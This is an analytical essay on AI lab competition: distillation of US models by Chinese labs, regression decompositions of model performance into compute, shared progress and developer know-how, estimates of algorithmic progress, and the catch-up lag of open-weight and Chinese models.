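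China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations in July (translated by Toner's research centre, CSET, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*) and again in September. In September, a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the American labs' objection that competitors are using it on their models in breach of their terms of service.

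### How much it helps

Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese labs distil American models, but says public information doesn't show how much they gain from it. She thinks distillation is probably not the main reason they keep up. Ho tries to quantify the gain. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so Ho asks whether distillation could make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

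In the clearest published example of one lab building on another's models, DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. It used about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens.

| Model | Parameters in use for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
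| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Ho estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and for a given MATH score by a factor of hundreds or more. Because these estimates differ so much, neither test is probably a good guide to the saving in general ability. Ho therefore looks for cases covering a wider range of tasks. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of the techniques involved, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, but people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

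From these examples, Ho tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If the reduction were fourfold, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute would perform as if it had two-fifths. The estimate is rough because one example measures tokens and another measures parameters, and neither translates exactly into compute. It also excludes the compute the rival used to train the teacher, which is why distillation is a clear case of spillover.

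The labs appear to have had more than enough data for this. If MiniMax's exchanges averaged about 10,000 tokens, 10 million of them would total 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used for the Qwen models. The extra tokens may not have helped in proportion, since many of the prompts were nearly identical.

The Qwen scores also show that a benchmark can exaggerate how much a student model has learned. On MATH, the smallest model gets 86% of R1's score with about a twenty-fifth as many active parameters, which on its own would suggest that it has nearly all of R1's ability. On GPQA, where guessing among the four answers gets 25%, R1 scores 46.5 points above chance and the smallest model only 8.8, or about 19% as much. Part of each score also comes from Qwen2.5, which could already solve some of the problems before DeepSeek fine-tuned it.

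Mathematics suits distillation because a fairly small set of procedures solves many problems, and a student model can learn them from worked examples. Factual knowledge takes up more of a model's capacity, and Ho notes that OpenAI's mini models do worse at recalling it. A developer can also choose prompts that resemble a well-known benchmark, which raises the model's score on that benchmark without making it much better at anything else.

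K3's results are similarly uneven. Mozilla reports that K3 ranked first on a test of website programming but trailed Fable 5 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional work graded by experts. A gap of that size means Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons. Distillation aimed at programming could produce this pattern, but so could Moonshot's decision to focus its own research on programming.

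Distilled examples also can't replace a lab's own reinforcement learning. Ho cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that a model usually has to learn from its own attempts to reason well across many kinds of task, so the lab still needs the environments and the chips to run them. Distillation mainly helps a lab catch up, and it works only on models that customers can use. Kratsios has argued that distillation may become less dependable as developers get better at detecting it (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). But a lab that has already caught up keeps the model it trained and can use that model to produce training data for the next one.

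## Separating compute, shared progress and company know-how in model performance

Records of papers, code, job moves and model outputs can show that something passed between labs, but rarely show how much the receiving lab gained. Another approach is to compare the finished models. If two companies train models with the same compute at about the same time and one model scores much higher, its developer probably has something the other lacks. If everyone's models improve over a year without more training compute, either a good idea has spread or many labs have had their own good ideas.

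Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied this reasoning to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and corrected the scores for lucky guesses. Most scores came from a public leaderboard that Hugging Face ran for open-weight models. The team added closed models from other sources and looked up by hand how many tokens developers had used. Many entries are versions of the same base model, so the sample contains far fewer independent training runs than models. The team traced 770 of the leaderboard models to 211 base models.

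### The equation

Percentages are awkward for this purpose, because raising a score from 95% to 97% is usually harder than raising it from 50% to 52%. Mertens and colleagues therefore converted each score to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has about 1 and 88% has about 2. They then fitted this equation to all the models at once:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.789 × log<sub>10</sub>(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

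The compute term uses the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Its coefficient means that ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds.

The period effect represents shared progress and is the same for every model released in the same period. There are three periods of nine to twelve months, and the first is the baseline. The developer effect is the same for all of a developer's models, whenever they came out. Ten well-known developers each have their own effect. The rest are divided into three groups by the size of their models, and the group with the smallest models is the baseline. The model effect is whatever remains, including luck, fine-tuning choices and errors in the data.

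### Turning effects into compute

Few people have a feel for log-odds, so the team converted each effect into a compute factor, *M*. This is the number by which a developer would have to multiply its compute to get the same gain without the advantage. Multiplying compute by *M* adds 0.789 × log<sub>10</sub>(*M*) to the log-odds. Setting that equal to the effect and solving gives

*M* = 10<sup>effect ÷ 0.789</sup>

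The effect for the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.692. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10<sup>0.877</sup> is about 7.5, so a developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match a model from the last period. The same calculation works for the developer effects, which the table measures relative to small developers.

| Developer | Effect | Standard error | Compute factor |
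|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 4.8 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6.2 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7.0 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 8.7 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60 |
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 |

The differences between companies are real, but this data gives poor estimates of them for the frontier labs. OpenAI's factor has a rough 95% interval from one-fifth to over 500, and neither Anthropic nor xAI differs reliably from the small developers. The precise estimates are for companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. So the regression supports the claim that some companies know how to get much more out of their compute, but it doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic is one of them.

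Models from the same company also differ in how efficiently they use compute. After allowing for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. A company with reliable proprietary methods should produce more consistent results than that, though some of the spread must come from bad compute estimates.

The effect of shared progress is 0.702 in the middle period and 0.692 in the last, so all the measured gain came by the middle period. The standard errors allow for some later progress, but the 7.5 figure is still a poor basis for calculating a steady annual rate.

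### Shares of the variation

Mertens and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. This is difficult because the factors overlap. Newer models tend to use more compute, for example, and some companies train only large models. Suppose that compute alone explains 40% of the variation, the developer alone explains 30%, and both together explain 50%. Adding compute to the analysis first attributes 40% to compute and 10% to the developer, while adding the developer first attributes 30% to the developer and 20% to compute.

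A Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. In this example, compute gets 30% and the developer 20%. With three factors, there are six possible orders.

| | All 809 models | 122 models from major developers |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 32% | 45% |
| Shared progress and developer together | 21% | 19% |
| Model effect | 47% | 36% |

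The team attributes 14–18% of the variation to the developer, which leaves only a few percent for shared progress. These are shares of the differences between models, so the small share for shared progress doesn't show that labs gain little from one another. An improvement that every lab adopts at once raises all the scores without creating any differences. The Transformer is the extreme case. Labs had adopted it before the sample began, so its benefit is in the constant and the compute coefficient, and none of it is in the share for shared progress. The compute factor is a more useful measure of how much labs benefit from common knowledge, though it covers only what changed after 2022.

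### From Llama 2 to GPT-4.5

The study's best-known result concerns the rise in the top score, from 30.2% for Meta's Llama 2 70B in the first period to 84.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the last. The equation divides this increase as follows.

| Component | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Model-specific | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

The parts differ slightly from the total because of rounding. By these estimates, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2. That increase alone would have raised Llama 2's score from 30% to about 89%. Shared progress and the change of developer, without the extra compute, would have raised it to about 54%. The developer line compares OpenAI with Meta, so it doesn't measure how much either company improved.

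MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from the group behind the study, attributes 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to scale. The underlying figures are 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. These are shares of a model's whole score, and they depend on the compute level chosen as the starting point, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. The changes in the table don't depend on that choice.

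They still depend on GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has never published. The study uses an estimate of about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, that comes to between 1 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The study's figure is about seven times the top of that range. Another Epoch AI estimate is only 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but it appears to have been inferred from benchmark scores, which would make using it here circular.

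With the hardware-based range and the same coefficient, compute would contribute 1.7 to 2.3 instead of 2.9, and the model-specific part would shrink from −1.3 to between −0.2 and −0.7. Mertens and colleagues take the −1.3 to mean that GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, but much of it may come from an overestimate of the model's compute.

The team reran the analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates, which made DeepSeek-V3 the top model of the last period. Compute then contributed +1.5 and shared progress +0.7. The published components sum to 1.2, but the rise between the two scores is about 1.8, so the table contains an error. Compute is still the largest component listed.

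A bigger problem is that the benefit of compute varies between models. Among the major developers' smaller models, ten times as much compute adds 1.096 to the log-odds, but among their larger ones it adds only 0.467. With the second figure, compute's contribution to GPT-4.5's lead over Llama 2 falls to 1.7. The effect of shared progress among the larger models is 0.799, so its compute factor becomes 10<sup>0.799 ÷ 0.467</sup>, or about 50. That estimate is very rough because it comes from only 61 models, and overestimates of closed models' compute could have lowered the 0.467 figure. Compute probably accounts for more of the frontier's rise than anything else, but the data don't support the claim that it accounts for "nearly all of it".

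### Doing the same with less

Below the frontier, reaching a given score now takes far less compute than it used to. Mertens and colleagues compared the first model from a major developer to reach 15% on the corrected scale, Google's Flan-UL2, with the smallest one to do so, Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia's model used about 50 times less compute and scored slightly higher. Its lower compute reduced its score by 1.4 in log-odds, but shared progress added 0.7 and the developer effect added 0.8.

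Minitron is a strange example of efficiency, though. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes how Nvidia made it by cutting down a parent model with 15.6 billion parameters and then distilling the parent into what was left. The study's figure for Minitron's compute matches the distillation alone. According to the paper, training the parent took roughly 150 times as much compute. With that included, Minitron needed about three times more compute than Flan-UL2. Nvidia could spread the parent's compute over several small models, but a rival without such a parent couldn't have made Minitron with only the compute the study reports.

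### Who has an advantage and where it came from

Nvidia distilled its own model, so "company know-how" is a fair description of that gain, but it would be misleading if the teacher had belonged to another company. A lab's developer effect in the equation rises whether the lab invents something itself or distills a rival's model, hires the rival's staff or buys data from the same supplier. Microsoft's high factor may partly reflect gains from other companies. Its Phi models are a standard example of small models that do well after training on synthetic data, meaning text written by other models. If another company's model wrote that text, part of Microsoft's measured advantage is a spillover from that company.

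The opposite mistake is possible with shared progress. A period effect is an improvement that models have in common. It could arise because many labs read the same paper, solved the same problem privately, or distilled the same popular model. The period effect is therefore closer to an upper limit on what recently spread than a measurement of it, and even as an upper limit it misses ideas that only some labs picked up.

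Either effect may also reflect tuning to the test. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a set of hard mathematics problems, the factor for shared progress rose from 7.5 to 11, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suspect that some developers had targeted mathematics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found similar specialisation in Anthropic's models, which scored higher than their general ability predicted on a programming test and lower on a test that involved images. A developer effect estimated from a single benchmark therefore partly reflects which skills the developer prioritised.

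Assuming that developer effects never change causes a subtler error. Suppose a lab triples its compute and gets better at training models every year. Its fixed effect can't rise, so some of the improvement ends up in the model effects. Some also ends up in the compute coefficient, because the lab's later models have both more compute and better methods. This would make compute look more powerful than it is. The team found similar results with finer time periods, but it had too few models per company to let each company's effect vary over time.

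### Reasoning models

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on how much compute such models use while answering. Adding the ten back did not change the Shapley shares. In that analysis, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor.

Leaving them out matters more now that the best models are all reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new post-training methods achieve the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but beat it on many useful tasks. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the leading models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

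The compute term can't explain an improvement that came with less compute, so GPT-5's advantage would have to appear in the terms for OpenAI, the period or the model. Which one would depend on the dates in the sample. In late 2024, OpenAI was nearly the only developer with reasoning models, so the advance would have looked like a developer effect. It would have looked like shared progress a year later, when most of OpenAI's rivals had reasoning models too.

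This doesn't mean chips stopped mattering, because the equation counts only the final training run. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Nobody appears to have repeated the three-way decomposition for reasoning models. Epoch AI's running list of its work, *AI software progress*, includes an estimate that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks, but no breakdown by developer. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) covers the compute used to answer questions rather than to train models. It divides each open model's average accuracy by the logarithm of the operations the model used, and finds that newer models generally do better. This measures progress over time but doesn't separate public methods from private ones.

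Ho and colleagues come closest to making this separation. They combined 38 benchmarks into one scale and placed 179 models on it, including reasoning models. To estimate the effect of compute alone, they compared models of different sizes within the same Llama family, where Meta had used the same training recipe. This avoids crediting compute with gains that came from better methods. They then measured how far the best models had risen above the level their compute would predict, and concluded that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. However, the results varied widely across the three Llama families, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold reduction a year.

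### Where the gains come from

A period effect shows that later models perform better with the same compute, but people disagree about why. The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimated from published results that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given performance had fallen about threefold a year. That amounts to a factor of roughly 22,000 from 2012 to 2023.

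In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small Transformers, removed well-known improvements such as newer activation functions and optimisers, and measured how much more compute the older versions needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, well below the 21.7 expected from multiplying the individual gains. Thompson is an author of both this paper and the Mertens study.

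The missing gains depended on scale. Before the Transformer, most language models were LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending both designs' performance curves to 2023 compute levels gives a factor of 352. Developers also changed how they divide compute between a bigger model and more text. OpenAI's 2020 advice favoured bigger models, and DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper corrected it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction contributed another factor of 3.7. Multiplying these two factors by 2.6 for everything else gives a total of about 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

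If this is right, most of the measured progress came from two ideas that Google and DeepMind published openly, and the labs with the most compute gained the most from them. But the result extrapolates far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had about 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change it a lot. The earlier study concluded from its own data that improvements had a negligible effect on the slope.

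Steven Byrnes builds on these experiments in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Byrnes argues that once a field has switched from LSTMs to Transformers, later growth in the gap between them shouldn't count as new algorithmic progress, because nobody is improving the algorithm. Apart from the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 total probably less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. Byrnes attributes the rest of what people call algorithmic progress to better data, ways of handling longer texts, engineering for particular chips, and new abilities, such as reasoning, that can't be measured as gains in efficiency.

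Byrnes also suspects double counting in a well-known guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that such improvements are now worth a factor of about four a year. Suppose a lab buys more chips, but they are so hard to coordinate that they run at 40% of peak speed, down from 60%. Its engineers then get them back to 60%. The lab may record a 1.5-fold gain from better software, but an outsider comparing the two years sees only more chips running at the same speed as before. Multiplying the software gain by the growth in chips would count that gain twice.

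Byrnes acknowledges having no experience training language models, and commenters objected to parts of the argument. One listed many techniques in recent DeepSeek and Moonshot models that Gundlach and colleagues never tested. A member of Gundlach's team replied that they had set out to explain the period up to 2023 and that most of these techniques came later. The same commenter pointed to Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model that needed roughly a tenth as much compute as two openly documented model families from 2023 to reach the same score on one benchmark. The commenter took this as evidence of better algorithms. Byrnes replied that DeepMind had also trained on about 20 times as much text from books, so the advantage could just as well come from Google's private collection of scanned books. A regression would show a large developer effect in either case, but a rival could copy an algorithm much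 more easily than it could acquire the books.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports the best experiment on data so far. Patel and Han took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on combinations of the two. Moving from the oldest dataset to the newest improved performance as much as 12 times more compute would, and moving from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to 3.7 times more. Since every recipe and dataset was public, this is direct evidence of gains that were available to any lab. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may help large models less, because they have more capacity to learn from mediocre text. They also think many new recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment with small models can't detect.

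In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach is less convinced that better text is the main cause. Using records from a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible, Gundlach estimates progress of about 1.6 times a year with the data held fixed. The original GPT-2 probably went over the same text many times. Gundlach argues that OpenAI could have saved much of the compute by collecting more text and using it once, even if the text were no better.

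At the other extreme, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes post-training and covers only the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | One small model, same data, 2019–2026 | 1.6× |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6× |
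| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, rebuilt from experiments, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, from published results, 2012–2023 | 3× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress only, 2022–2025 | About 3.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models, many benchmarks | 6× |
| MIRI | The cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |

The figure for Mertens and colleagues spreads their 7.5 over the 19 or 20 months between the midpoints of the first and last periods. Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate includes. The lowest estimates come from small models and leave out post-training, while the highest may include distilled models without counting the compute used for their teacher models. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of about tenfold a year including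 post-training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Among these estimates, only Mertens and colleagues try to separate what labs share from what they keep to themselves.

### Whether compute and ideas can be separated

The Mertens equation adds the contributions of compute and know-how together. This is only correct if a good idea multiplies everybody's effective compute by the same number, whether they have a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only as long as a developer has the compute to use them:

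capability = (the smaller of algorithm quality and compute) × compute

Suppose compute and algorithm quality both start at 10, so capability is 100. Doubling only compute raises capability to 200. Doubling only algorithm quality leaves it at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling both raises it to 400. If compute is doubled first, it accounts for 100 of the 300-point gain and algorithms account for 200. If algorithm quality is doubled first, it contributes nothing and compute accounts for all 300. A Shapley decomposition would average the two orders, attributing 200 to compute and 100 to algorithms.

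Those numbers divide credit by convention and don't measure how much a lab depends on each input. A lab that had the chips but lost access to the better algorithms would reach 200 instead of 400, and one that had the algorithms but not the chips would reach only 100. The two losses, 200 and 300, add up to more than the whole gain because each input adds little without the other. So even if compute deserves most of the credit for GPT-4.5's score, OpenAI could have depended heavily on a published idea to make use of that compute.

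Mertens and colleagues tested whether compute became more valuable over time, as it should if new methods work better at scale. Their estimate for the first period was 0.642, and those for the later periods were 0.128 and 0.160 higher, but the standard errors were larger than the increases. The test was also unlikely to detect the changes that Gundlach and colleagues consider most important, because the Transformer and the Chinchilla paper both came out before the sample begins, so their effect is already part of the 0.789. If labs were still training LSTMs, the same chips would probably have produced a much smaller improvement.

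Compute also helps labs find ideas. Epoch AI notes that most of the compute AI labs pay for goes to experiments, and that a lab with more compute can check whether a method still works at large scale. Some of what the regression attributes to company know-how therefore comes from having more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may also have found methods that suit large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for different ideas and found them.

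A direct test would be to train two models, one with an old recipe and one with a current recipe, each with as much compute as a frontier model. Hardly anyone outside the frontier labs has enough chips for that, and a frontier lab would have to devote months of chip time to a model it expects to be worse.

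## How long it takes other labs to catch up

Release dates and test scores are a simpler way to measure how closely labs follow one another. Catch-up time is the time between the release of the first model to reach a level of capability and the release of the first model from a given rival, or group of rivals, to match it. Calculating it doesn't require knowing how much compute either lab used, so it works even for labs that disclose nothing about their training. But it includes the effect of everything that helped the rival catch up, including its own research.

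### How to read the lag off a chart

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a Progress Index that scores models from different years on one scale. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the index to measure how long each major open-weight model lagged behind closed models. The lag is the number of days from when a closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights came out.

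Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days earlier, on 1 September. On 3 December, Raschka gave the lag as 93 days, which is the time since 1 September, although neither model had changed.

Open-weight developers took 64 days to reach Fable 5.1's level. The 93-day figure is how old that level was by December, when K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and it grows by one every day until a better open model comes out. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) presents the 93 days as the time Moonshot took, which is 29 days too many. One could also argue for 52 days, the time from Fable 5.1's release to 23 October, when Moonshot unveiled K3.1 Pro (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026).

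Studies that average the lag over every day get longer lags than studies that look only at release days, even with the same scores. If open models arrive at regular intervals and each is equally far behind on arrival, then

average lag = lag at release + half the time between releases

With a lag of 64 days at release and a new model every 100 days, the average would be 114 days.

Gaps in points fluctuate in the same way. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that in October, Artificial Analysis expected K3.1 Pro's weights to cut the gap between the best open and closed models on its separate Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model 55 points, then the fourth-highest score. By early December, it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes. Revisions to the index could explain some of that change, but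 closed labs had also released stronger models in the meantime.

### The GPT-3 case

Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities measured how long other developers took to match GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. Meta's OPT-175B, the first equally good model with openly released weights, came after 23 months.

The seven months run from OpenAI's publication of its paper to the date DeepMind produced Gopher, which was not yet public. Cottier estimates that OpenAI published four months later than it could have, and that DeepMind delayed publishing the Gopher paper by nine months. Counting from when OpenAI could have published, DeepMind took about 11 months to produce Gopher. An outsider counting from OpenAI's publication to the Gopher paper's, in December 2021, would have measured 19 months.

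Compute and expertise were the two main obstacles to replicating GPT-3, and more of one could partly make up for less of the other. Cottier estimates that a developer with only about $2 million for compute would have needed the talent and hardware of the top three to seven labs. With about $10 million, it could have afforded more failed runs and needed only about four people with a combined two years' experience of large models. OpenAI spent about $49 million in total, including experiments. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had tried and failed to replicate GPT-3 by the time of the study.

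The 23-month gap also depended on developers' willingness to release their weights. Cottier found nine GPT-3-like models that came out before OPT-175B, and none of their developers had made the weights widely available. Even Meta required researchers to apply for access to OPT-175B.

### Current estimates for open-weight models

Most recent studies compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. Epoch AI measures the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Open-weight models lagged by an average of four months from January to May 2026, up from three in an earlier estimate covering January 2023 to October 2025.

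Two government bodies run their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests a wider range of skills. It has evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and a newer model from Zhipu, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

Mozilla used data from METR, a research group that estimates how long a task can be, in hours of human work, before a model fails half the time.

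| Source | What it tests | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | The best on each day | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | Fitted trend | 4.4 months |
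| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Four fields | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month average lag depends on a generous definition of catching up. Its researchers resampled the benchmark scores repeatedly, recalculating the index each time. If an open model beat an earlier closed one in at least 5% of the resamples, they counted it as having plausibly caught up. Requiring the open model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's would raise the average lag to six months.

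The gap in points supports the longer figure. According to Epoch AI, open models trailed by an average of 8 ECI points, and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that rate, 8 points take about seven months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the gap was about 7 points, and the new estimate has a 90% interval of 7 to 11, so the increase is only weak evidence that open models have fallen further behind.

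Mozilla's figure depends on how fast closed models improve. Its analysts found that the best closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could, and that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models. The lag is therefore

log<sub>2</sub>(1.74) × 5.5 months = 4.4 months

The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) puts the doubling time at about four months in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* At that rate, the same ratio would mean a lag of only 3.2 months. When the frontier advances faster, the same gap in ability corresponds to less time, so a shrinking lag doesn't necessarily mean that rivals are getting closer in ability.

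The lag also depends on the kind of task. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. But on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. AISI also can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. Its estimates for models from most of 2025 had been longer, at 6 to 10 months.

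The lag can look much shorter on benchmarks that developers choose themselves. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched closed models that were about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but on CAISI's benchmarks it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and some weren't public, so DeepSeek couldn't have trained on those.

CAISI combined the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

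chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(ability − difficulty)</sup>)

It then rescaled ability so that 200 points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus would succeed about 76% of the time. The two were almost equal on GPQA, a public set of science questions, with 90% and 91%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and Opus scored 60%. Either training aimed at public benchmarks or a real weakness in long programming tasks could explain this pattern.

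Testers can also underestimate open models. AISI says it probably underestimated them slightly because it didn't adapt its setup to them. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics without the prompt that Zhipu recommends, the model's scores were 5–10% lower.

### Kimi K3 and the gap between the US and China

Chinese companies make most of the leading open models, but the gap between open and closed models isn't quite the same as the gap between China and the US, because some Chinese models are closed and Meta and Amazon have released open ones. Epoch AI finds that American labs have built every model at the frontier of its index since 2023. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

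Caixin Global (2026) reports Stanford's much-quoted finding that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart, which makes the gap sound smaller. That difference in scores could represent two weeks or six months of progress, depending on how quickly scores on that test were rising.

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some people concluded that China had caught up with the United States. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American officials had taken comfort in estimates of a lead of six to 12 months. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month gap. Support for his claim varies depending on which index is used to measure the gap.

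| Index | Closed models nearest to K3 | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 37–49 days |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | GPT-5.5 | 95 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 133–161 days |

The 95-day lag is Raschka's figure and runs to the release of K3's weights. The other lags are from scaling01 and run to Moonshot's announcement on 16 July. They are ranges because K3 scored between two closed models, and the lag depends on which one the analyst counts from. The 37-day lag puts Fable 5's release in June, although the Moonshot employee who joked about a 15-day training run had claimed it came out on 1 July.

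According to scaling01, agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and K3 is good at both. It was much weaker on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and scored below a seven-month-old model. scaling01's ECI score for K3 was preliminary, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. Based on the release dates in Epoch AI's table, that interval corresponds to a lag of between just under three months and just over seven.

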